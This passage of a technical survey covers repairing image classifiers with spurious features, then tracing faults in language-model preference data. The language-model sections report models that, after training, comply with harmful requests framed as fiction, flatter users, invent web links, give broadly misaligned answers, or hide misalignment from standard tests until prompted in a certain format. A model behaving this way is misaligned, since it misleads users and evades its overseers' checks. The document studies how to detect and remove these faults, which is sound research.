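CFKD also has its own measure of progress, feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images in which the teacher judges that the object really changed class. It rises as the network comes to rely on the same evidence as the teacher, and it requires no group labels.

### Two methods that use no explanation

Engineers who have group labels can also retrain a network without an explanation of what it does. Delzer and Bender describe two common ways to do so.

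Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives each group a weight in training and raises the weights of groups with large losses. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and each small group in Squares supplies only 1% of them. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in the two large groups and 2 in the two small ones. Halving the loss in the small groups would lower the average by only 0.02. Even if all four groups had equal weights, the same change would lower the weighted average by 0.5.

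It can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, because networks generalise worse from small groups. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of eight images and 0.05 for a group of 392.

A network that has memorised the exceptions has almost no loss on them, so giving them more weight in the loss changes little by itself. Group DRO therefore also needs a strong penalty on large network parameters and early stopping.

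Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes every layer except the last, which it retrains on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. This can work if the network has already learned the valid feature but gives it too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight images, the whole set has 32. DFR works better with images that were not used in the original training.

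### Comparing the methods with little data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They used the image sets from their SpRAy tests and added 1,507 images of follicles. They made two versions of every set except the follicles. The symmetric version has two small groups, as in the Squares data described earlier. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and the other is lopsided, so there is only one small group.

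Each small group in these sets had eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. The follicle dataset kept its natural imbalance, with 7.8% of the images in its smallest group. For each dataset, all the methods started from the same ResNet-18, and all except CFKD received the true group labels. The table gives average group accuracy on test images in percent, and the last row is calculated from the others.

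| Dataset | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | **94.5** |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | **92.4** | 91.5 |
| Smiling and watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Smiling and watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | **86.6** |
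| Blond hair and gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Blond hair and gender, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | **87.2** |
| Tissue and hospital, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
| Tissue and hospital, asymmetric | 75.4 | **81.8** | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles and size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |
| Mean | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

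CFKD had the best score in six of the nine cases and came second in two. It was the only method that made much difference when the spurious feature was gender, which shows in many parts of a face. Its lead over DFR on the follicles is less certain, because the test set had only about 150 images and one or two of them could account for the lead.

On the asymmetric tissue set, CFKD brought no improvement, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO reached 75.6% in the worst group. Delzer and Bender could not determine why CFKD failed. The generated tissue looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could judge whether a changed image really showed cancer. Even on the symmetric tissue set, where CFKD's average accuracy was good, its worst group reached only 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. Worst-group accuracy could matter more than the average for a medical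 classifier.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, since setting aside fresh ones would have left fewer for training the original network. On most of the sets, the network already classified all 32 balanced images correctly, which left DFR almost no error to learn from. On the follicle set, where DFR had 372 balanced images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second.

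Bender is also the lead developer of CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. CFKD's scores are identical in both papers on the five datasets the papers share, so the comparison does not independently replicate them. DFR's scores differ on four of the five, by 4 to 10 points and in both directions. Results with so little data evidently depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

The comparison both helped and hindered CFKD. Its teacher was an oracle trained on equal numbers of images from every group, so CFKD had indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. But it ran for only one round with mostly standard settings, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used settings chosen through extensive searches.

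A human teacher would have had to make 4,000 decisions, judging four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. Labelling every image by hand for a known feature would take 1,000. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when nobody knows which feature to label.

### Using SpRAy's labels instead of true ones

True group labels are rare in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. SpRAy's labels were good enough to use for only five of the nine datasets. Each cell gives average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy labels.

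| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling and watermark, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Tissue and hospital, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
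| Follicles and size | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Of the 20 scores, 14 fell, five rose and one stayed the same. RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both the watermark and the follicles, and on the follicles it scored below the unrepaired network. P-ClArC still scored higher than the unrepaired network every time.

Wrong labels cannot explain all of these changes. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC gained seven points on one version and P-ClArC lost nine on the other.

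### Choosing settings with two images per group

A likelier cause is how Delzer and Bender chose settings. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require choosing a layer and a type of concept vector, and RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength. For each method they tried many combinations and kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two validation images, a small group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

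A longer search can make the final choice of repair worse when the validation set has only four images from the two small groups. Suppose a poor repair gets 30% of the images in these groups right. Its chance of getting all four validation images right is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But if an engineer tries 200 settings that are all this poor, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 80%. A good repair that gets 80% of such images right would get all four right only 41% of the time.

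This happened with P-ClArC on the asymmetric set for blond hair. Projecting at the sixth layer gave the best test accuracy, but selection on the validation images led to the first layer. On the follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6%, while one that differed only in the type of concept vector would have scored 81.1%. SpRAy's labels for the watermark were good enough for RR-ClArC to produce a good repair, but not to identify it on the validation images. The network ranked twelfth on those images would have done about as well on the test as the best one obtained with true labels.

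This problem affected DFR and Group DRO less because they had few settings to choose. CFKD avoided it by using feedback accuracy, which it measures on many generated images.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the engineer already has.

| Method | What someone has to supply | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pixels | Marks on some training images | About 73% more time per round of training |
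| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | A few passes through a small set |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all images | Hundreds of passes, but under two hours |
| RR-ClArC | Labels for the feature in a sample of images | Sometimes over 200 passes, for each setting tried |
| CFKD | A judgement on each counterfactual | The highest, mostly for generating images |

The times for marked pixels come from Dreyer and colleagues, and the others from Delzer and Bender's small datasets.

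If group labels are available and the smallest group has hundreds of images, DFR is the sensible method to try first, preferably on images that the network has not seen. If it does not help enough, the network may not have learned the valid feature at all. Group DRO is then an option because it can also change the earlier layers. Both methods suit the pneumonia networks because the hospital is recorded for every X-ray, so the group labels take no extra work, and nobody has to know which marks in the image reveal the hospital.

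When group labels are available but the smallest group has only a few images, RR-ClArC has the most potential among the methods that use labels. P-ClArC is a faster and more stable alternative. The engineer should try only a few settings, and a few dozen more validation images from the small groups would probably help more than a longer search.

The gradient penalty suits a spurious feature that always appears in a place someone can mark, and it works even when every training image follows the spurious pattern. DFR and Group DRO cannot work then, because some groups have no images. CFKD still works because it generates the missing images, and it is also the best choice when nobody knows what the fault is. But it needs a teacher who can judge generated images reliably, and an engineer should still check accuracy in each group afterwards if any labels are available.

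### Faster counterfactuals

Computing time has been a serious obstacle to using CFKD. SCE makes about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on a fast graphics card, so the 4,000 images for one of the small datasets would take more than two days. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much faster generator, the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE).

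DiDAE edits an image without searching for the change step by step. It passes the image through an existing vision network, such as CLIP, and expresses the output as a combination of directions from a dictionary, which can come from a sparse autoencoder. It then shifts that output along one direction, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. At the speeds Bender and colleagues report, editing 4,000 images would take about a minute and a half for Squares, five minutes for faces and three hours for tissue.

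The table shows how much of the network's remaining error CFKD removed with each generator. The SCE figures for faces and tissue come from single runs.

| Generator | Squares | Blond hair and gender | Tissue and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 77.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

DiDAE did worse on Squares and better on faces. Its lead on tissue is uncertain because its results there varied by about 10 points between runs.

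The teacher can also save work by judging a whole direction at once instead of every image. All the changes along one direction should mean the same thing, so the teacher can look at a page of examples and give one verdict. On Squares this worked as well as judging every image (80.1% against 79.2% in the same run). On faces it removed only 20.9% of the error, compared with 32.7% when the teacher judged every image, because some directions mixed several features and one verdict could not be right for every image.

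The October tests also compared retraining with deletion, using a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. Projecting out the spurious direction removed 53.4% of the error on Squares and 22.6% on faces, while retraining on counterfactuals removed 84.7% and 70.6%. A large network can represent the same feature along several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place.

DiDAE can also search for unknown faults by trying every direction that seems to matter and counting how often a change in that direction flips the classifier's prediction. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, it found one spurious feature that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, graffiti, and a new one, a view along railway tracks. One round of CFKD on the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The test included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars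 with tracks, and the classifier had misclassified one of each, so the gain is about what correcting a single photograph would produce.

On ImageNet photographs like these, many of the changes redrew the whole scene instead of adding tracks to it. A teacher then has to decide which of several differences the classifier responded to.

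## Finding faults in a language model's training data

In most of the image tests, a person could look at individual training examples or sort them into a few groups. Chatbots learn from far more material. One stage of training can use hundreds of thousands of pairs of long answers, and an engineer may need to find the few hundred pairs that teach a fault nobody has thought of.

### Preference training

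Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The better answer is called the chosen answer and the other the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, starts with a model that can already follow instructions and keeps a frozen copy of it for comparison. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the change for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ turns βΔ into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

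At the start, Δ is 0 and σ is 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, Δ becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β equal to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The loss depends on which answer was labeled better, not on why. If chosen answers also tend to contain more bold text or flattery, the model can lower its loss by producing more of either.

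### Forecasting what the pairs will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for such features before training. The paper comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, a product for people who train models.

They used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo models. They ran both answers in each pair through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training, and used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to record which were active. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

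A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. It scores 1 if it is present only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average of its features' scores. Suppose a cluster has four features related to refusing, and a pair's rejected answer refuses while the chosen one complies. If three of the features are present only in the rejected answer and the fourth is in neither, the cluster scores −0.75.

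The labels might favour refusals for some requests and penalise them for others, which an average over all pairs would hide. Bhalla and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the content of their answers, and compared each cluster's average score inside a group with its average outside. Suppose the refusal cluster averages −0.30 among requests for crime fiction and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.35 suggests that training on these pairs will make the model refuse such requests less often. An engineer can then open the group and read the pairs responsible.

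The researchers grouped the pairs without looking at which answer was chosen. Otherwise they would have grouped pairs whose labels favoured the same features, and finding that preference in the group would have been circular. They also compared each group with the rest of the data, which cancels effects that occur everywhere, such as chosen answers being longer and so containing more features. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

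A second version of the method starts by finding prompts that share certain features, then measures how their chosen answers differ from their rejected ones. This can reveal habits limited to one kind of question, which often makes up about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

### What the forecast got right

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO training. They then compared the change in each cluster's activity with the forecast. The forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). For the version of the method that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58, probably because rare prompts have little effect on the model.

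That is a good result for a forecast made before training, but it is narrower than Goodfire's own summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, may suggest. The summary presents it as predicting which behaviours training will strengthen, whereas the R² describes clusters of features. A few large changes, in formatting for example, could produce a high R² even if the forecasts for small changes were poor. The test prompts also came from the training dataset. Because the same autoencoder supplied both the forecast and the measured outcome, a behaviour missing from its dictionary would be missing from both.

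The forecasts did lead the researchers to real faults. DPO on Dolci raised benchmark scores but made the model more likely to help with harmful requests. The researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The chosen answer often complied because the request was presented as fiction. In one of Goodfire's examples, a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character has illegally made a handgun fully automatic. The model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterwards. After DPO, the model also refused harmless requests less often, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

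Ordinary safety tests would have caught that drop, so forecasting is more useful for faults that nobody would have tested for. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although general tests of flattery showed almost no change. It gave more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were made up. It also more readily wrote stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This came from preference pairs in which the chosen answer contained the scene and the rejected one was a polite refusal.

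Ai2 (2026) emphasises that the researchers needed the individual pairs, the training recipes and the versions of the model from before and after DPO. Few developers publish all of these, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis on most commercial models. Ai2 has an interest in promoting the result because the result supports the case for open models like its own.

### Changing what the model learns from a pair

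Once an engineer has found an unwanted concept in the data, the simplest remedy is to delete the examples or words that express it. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three remedies that keep the data. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model has less reason to adopt it as a general habit. Steering does something similar by adding the concept's direction to the activations during training. Reward shaping changes the loss to

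−log σ(βΔ + λ*s*)

where *s* is how much more strongly the chosen answer expresses the concept than the rejected one, and λ is the strength of the correction. Suppose λ*s* is 1.39 for a pair in which the chosen answer is more flattering. The loss then starts at 0.22 instead of 0.69, as if the model had already learned the preference. The gradient with respect to βΔ has a size of 1 − σ, so it starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the pair changes the model less. If both answers are equally flattering, *s* is 0 and the pair has its usual effect.

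They tested the remedies for the loss of safety on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only one that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in benchmark scores. A larger λ could make a model refuse harmful requests more often than it had before DPO. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement. Steering on the rejected answers worked better than steering on the chosen ones, which weakened the refusal direction itself. That weakening fits a wider worry that training on an internal signal can make that signal unreliable for later checks.

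The corrections were less precise when they targeted formatting. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, but most methods reduced the other kinds as well. Corrections based on autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less. The autoencoder may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, so correcting one would leave the others unchanged.

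### Planted goblins and real ones

Bhalla and colleagues tested the four remedies on a fault they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the instruction-following examples and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs, so that the preferred answers used the word "goblin" as a metaphor. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to questions from OLMES, a collection of benchmarks. Each remedy greatly reduced that share.

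The test is good evidence that the remedies can remove a known habit, but weak evidence that the method would have discovered it. The researchers already knew about the goblins, and they computed the goblin direction from a separate set of examples written for that purpose. Goodfire nevertheless presents the test as proof that the method can both find and fix a fault. Goblins are also an easy target because a single word identifies them. Deleting individual words worked less well for broader traits, such as overconfidence.

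The idea came from a real fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched. The company later noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

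OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without such words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it had to add an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding assistant.

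This investigation did not use the model's internal features. Counting words and comparing rewards was enough because people had already noticed the habit and could search for it by name. Forecasting from features is more useful for habits nobody has noticed.

### Faults that remained

Bhalla and colleagues had less success with the narrow habits they found. For four of these habits, they reported the best result from all the remedies they tried. Each habit became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented links more often than it had before DPO. They could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

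The researchers think the concepts were too entangled. To separate flattery about physics from flattery in general, a model needs examples of both, and Dolci had few clear examples of flattery outside physics. When they tried to reduce all flattery instead, reward shaping brought it back to about its level before DPO but no lower, and a very large λ reduced benchmark scores. Making the model more playful was much easier, though it also lowered benchmark accuracy somewhat.

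In another case, the researchers deleted the preference pairs that taught the model to write a kind of questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model write more of it. They then found a second source, a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data from the earlier instruction-following stage. Deleting the pairs that teach a fault may therefore not remove it, even if an engineer has identified them correctly.

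### Tracing one known behaviour

When a fault is already known, a single direction can be enough to find the training data that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After DPO, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor, but often complied if the user added "no more than 50 words".

The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get a probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's.

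Most of the highest-ranked pairs involved a request for offensive material, with a chosen answer that complied and a rejected one that refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO each time.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at mathematics |
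| Drop all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% | No clear loss in mathematics |

The last result is less precise than it looks. If all 20 models were equally common, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe.

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe worked better than removing 30,000 chosen by a language model that judged how toxic each answer was, or by a method that estimated each pair's influence from gradients. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

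Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. But the $30 does not include making the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 and generated 100 answers to each, with and without the added instruction, from both versions of the model. A language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. At the price per answer of the $500 ranking, the scoring alone would cost about $2,100. The language model may therefore be cheaper for tracing a single behaviour once.

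In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared similar methods on data that cause emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the training examples, removed the worst ones, retrained the model and had a language model score how "evil" its answers were.

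The paper's own method modifies influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects the error on one test answer. The modified version instead estimates the example's effect on the model's activations along a concept's direction, so the result depends less on the wording of one answer. This method gave the best results on all four of the paper's datasets. Two simpler scores use the activations without calculating gradients, and they did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many of the tests.

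| Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence on one test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Influence on a concept direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Training answer minus the model's own answer, along the direction | 142 seconds |
| Training answer along the direction | 57 seconds |

At these speeds, scoring 260,000 examples would take about three and a half days with influence functions and four hours with the fastest score. However, the fastest score can flag examples that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those has little effect on the model.

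### Tracing misaligned answers to features

OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders to find which internal features drive such answers. It first found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after harmful training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies several features related to being a helpful assistant that became less active after training on bad advice. It links them causally to good behaviour, so the fault involved losing useful features as well as gaining harmful ones.

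A feature whose activity changes a lot may still have little effect on the answers. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore estimated each feature's effect directly, much as SHIFT does for the professor-nurse classifier. They multiplied the gradient by the difference between the feature's activation and its average. They did this for a bad answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, then looked for features with very different effects on the two answers. The method requires only one model, so it also works when no earlier version is available.

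They applied the method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information. Using 35 pairs of answers, they selected the top 100 features from a dictionary of about 2 million. They tested each feature by suppressing it in the misaligned model and adding it to a normal one. More of these features changed the models' behaviour than of the 100 whose activity differed most between the two models. The same was true of a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

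The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a normal model increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. It was most active on heated political arguments, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

Those increases do not mean that the feature caused 53% or 40% of the original faults. Adding it produced aggressive and often violent text, which a grader would count as misaligned regardless of what caused the original answers. The estimated effects on the original answers are more relevant but approximate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not trace the feature to training examples or retrain a model without it.

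### Blocking a direction during training

An engineer who knows the unwanted directions can also block them during training without changing the data. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. A sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis finds candidate directions, and a person decides which ones represent unwanted concepts. During training, the method projects those directions out of the activations. Afterwards the model runs without the projection.

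Suppose a model can learn to write insecure code either by becoming more malicious in general or by learning a narrow rule about code. If a layer's activation is (3, 4) and the second number represents malice, the projection changes it to (3, 0). Increasing the second number then has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't increase it, and the model has to learn the narrow rule instead.

The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in tests of emergent misalignment, without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. It also worked on two other tasks with misleading training data. But a person has to recognise the right directions, and a concept could still influence the model if the model also represents it along other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) automates this choice by comparing a model before and after harmful training and testing which autoencoder features cause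 the misalignment.

Adding good data may work just as well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences, but not concept ablation. One defence steered the model along an "evil" direction during training, so that training would push its weights less in that direction. This prevented emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task.

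The best defence overall was to add ordinary instructions, paired with good answers, to the training data. The researchers chose answers to which an aligned model assigned a high probability and deliberately misaligned models a low one. They left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. This selection uses only the models' output probabilities, so nobody has to interpret a feature.

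Mixing in good data can also hide a fault. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code could look fine in standard tests but still give misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. An engineer who mixes in good data should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the bad data.

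## Whether the explanation caused the improvement

A network may improve after a repair guided by an explanation even if the explanation didn't help, because the same repair might have worked with a wrong explanation. Researchers can check this by repeating the repair with a random or irrelevant explanation as a control. Many studies lack this control. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, used pictures of what their network had learned to choose new filter sizes, but they report no test of sizes chosen without the pictures. Where researchers have run such controls, some well-known improvements turned out not to depend on the explanation.

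### Guiding a network to the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this kind of control on visual question answering (VQA), where a network chooses an answer to a question about a picture, such as "Is this food sweet?" Networks often guess from the question alone. If "no" is the usual answer to such questions in the training data, then "no" is a good guess whatever the picture shows.

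The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this habit because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. A standard network, UpDn, answered 84.0% of training questions correctly but only 40.1% of test questions.

Two earlier methods tried to fix this by training the network to use the same regions of the picture as people do. Both use the gradient to measure how sensitive an answer's score is to each region. HINT penalises the network if it ranks the regions differently from people's attention maps, which cover 9% of the data. SCR takes the important regions from people's written explanations. It penalises the network if the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that matters most for the right answer affects a wrong answer even more.

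Shrestha and colleagues repeated both methods with bad guidance. To guide the network toward irrelevant regions, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so it had to rely on whatever people ignored. To guide it toward random regions, they drew the scores at random, either once or anew on each pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Regions the network learned to use | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
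|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

All the versions improved test accuracy by eight or nine points, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. A network with human guidance and one with bad guidance were also both right or both wrong on 89% to 92% of the test questions.

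The human guidance changed what the networks relied on only a little. Among correct answers, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant ones only 29.8% of the time for HINT and 19.8% for SCR. Both figures were higher than for the versions with bad guidance. The experiment therefore shows that these two methods did not gain their accuracy by relying on the relevant regions, though it can't show what would happen if a network really learned to do so.

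### Forgetting the usual answers

All the versions lowered training accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and Shrestha and colleagues think this is why they worked. Both methods add a penalty that competes with fitting the training answers, whichever regions the network is trained to use. A network that fits those answers less closely relies less on their biases.

Suppose "no" is correct for 80% of the yes-or-no questions in training and 20% in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 80% in training and 20% in the test. If it loses this bias and answers at random, it scores 50% on both. Test accuracy has risen by 30 points, although the network still does not use the picture.

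The results by question type fit this account. Almost all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, and in VQA-CPv2 "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

| Network | Yes or no | Numbers | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, random regions redrawn every pass | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
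| Simple penalty, no regions | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

The method in the last row uses no guidance. Shrestha and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, it reached 48.9% on the whole test. On "other" questions, it did almost as well as SCR with relevant regions, so the nearly three-point advantage of relevant regions over random ones on those questions doesn't show that human guidance helped.

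How the penalty makes a network forget is less clear. If the penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss and the network can fit both freely, the best score for each answer is half what it would otherwise be. A score of 0.8 for "no" becomes 0.4, and 0.2 for "yes" becomes 0.1, so "no" still scores higher. The gain must come from how the penalty disturbs training before the network reaches those scores. Shrestha and colleagues do not work out how this happens.

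Forgetting the usual answers helps only when they change between training and testing. They stay the same in the VQAv2 benchmark, where UpDn scored 64.4%. HINT and SCR with relevant regions both lowered this score to 61.3%, and the simple penalty lowered it to 62.6%.

### When correct guidance matters

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that a better method can make use of human guidance. The method trains a network to answer correctly when it sees only the important objects, to be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones, to give unimportant objects little weight, and to match people's importance scores. It was tested on three sets of questions whose usual answers change between training and test. One set, CLEVR-XAI, has computer-generated pictures in which the relevant objects are known exactly.

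| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| No guidance, random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, human guidance | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random guidance | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random guidance made the network worse than no guidance on all three sets, so VisFIS's improvement depended on correct guidance. But HINT and SCR did not reliably beat the networks without guidance, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues. Hiding random objects during training (second row) gave 2.3 of the 7 points that VisFIS gained on CLEVR-XAI, without anyone having to mark anything.

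Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests were unfair to guidance because the data were flawed. These networks receive a list of objects found by a separate detector instead of pixels, and the detector makes mistakes. If the question is "What animal is in the picture?" and the detector has missed the cow, the guidance may point to some other object in the same place. In the GQA data, only about 30% of the training questions had all the information needed to answer them. Marking objects by position alone also selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 were relevant.

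They corrected the training data by inserting the missing objects and marking only objects that matched in both content and position, and they kept only the test questions with complete information. The table shows how many points each method gained over an unguided network with the same kind of input, on questions whose usual answers had changed. AttAlign is a simpler method that adjusts the network's attention weights to match the guidance.

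| Method | Original training, all questions | Original training, complete questions | Corrected training, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +1.7 | +6.3 |

This supports the idea that pointing a network to the right evidence can help when that evidence is present, but not the original claim about HINT and SCR, which gained eight or nine points on VQA-CPv2 even when pointed to random regions. The table also omits random guidance, so the extra penalties could still account for part of the gains. Even without guidance, correcting the training data raised accuracy on the complete questions by 6.6 points, more than any of the methods added. The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which has vaguer questions and sparser annotations.

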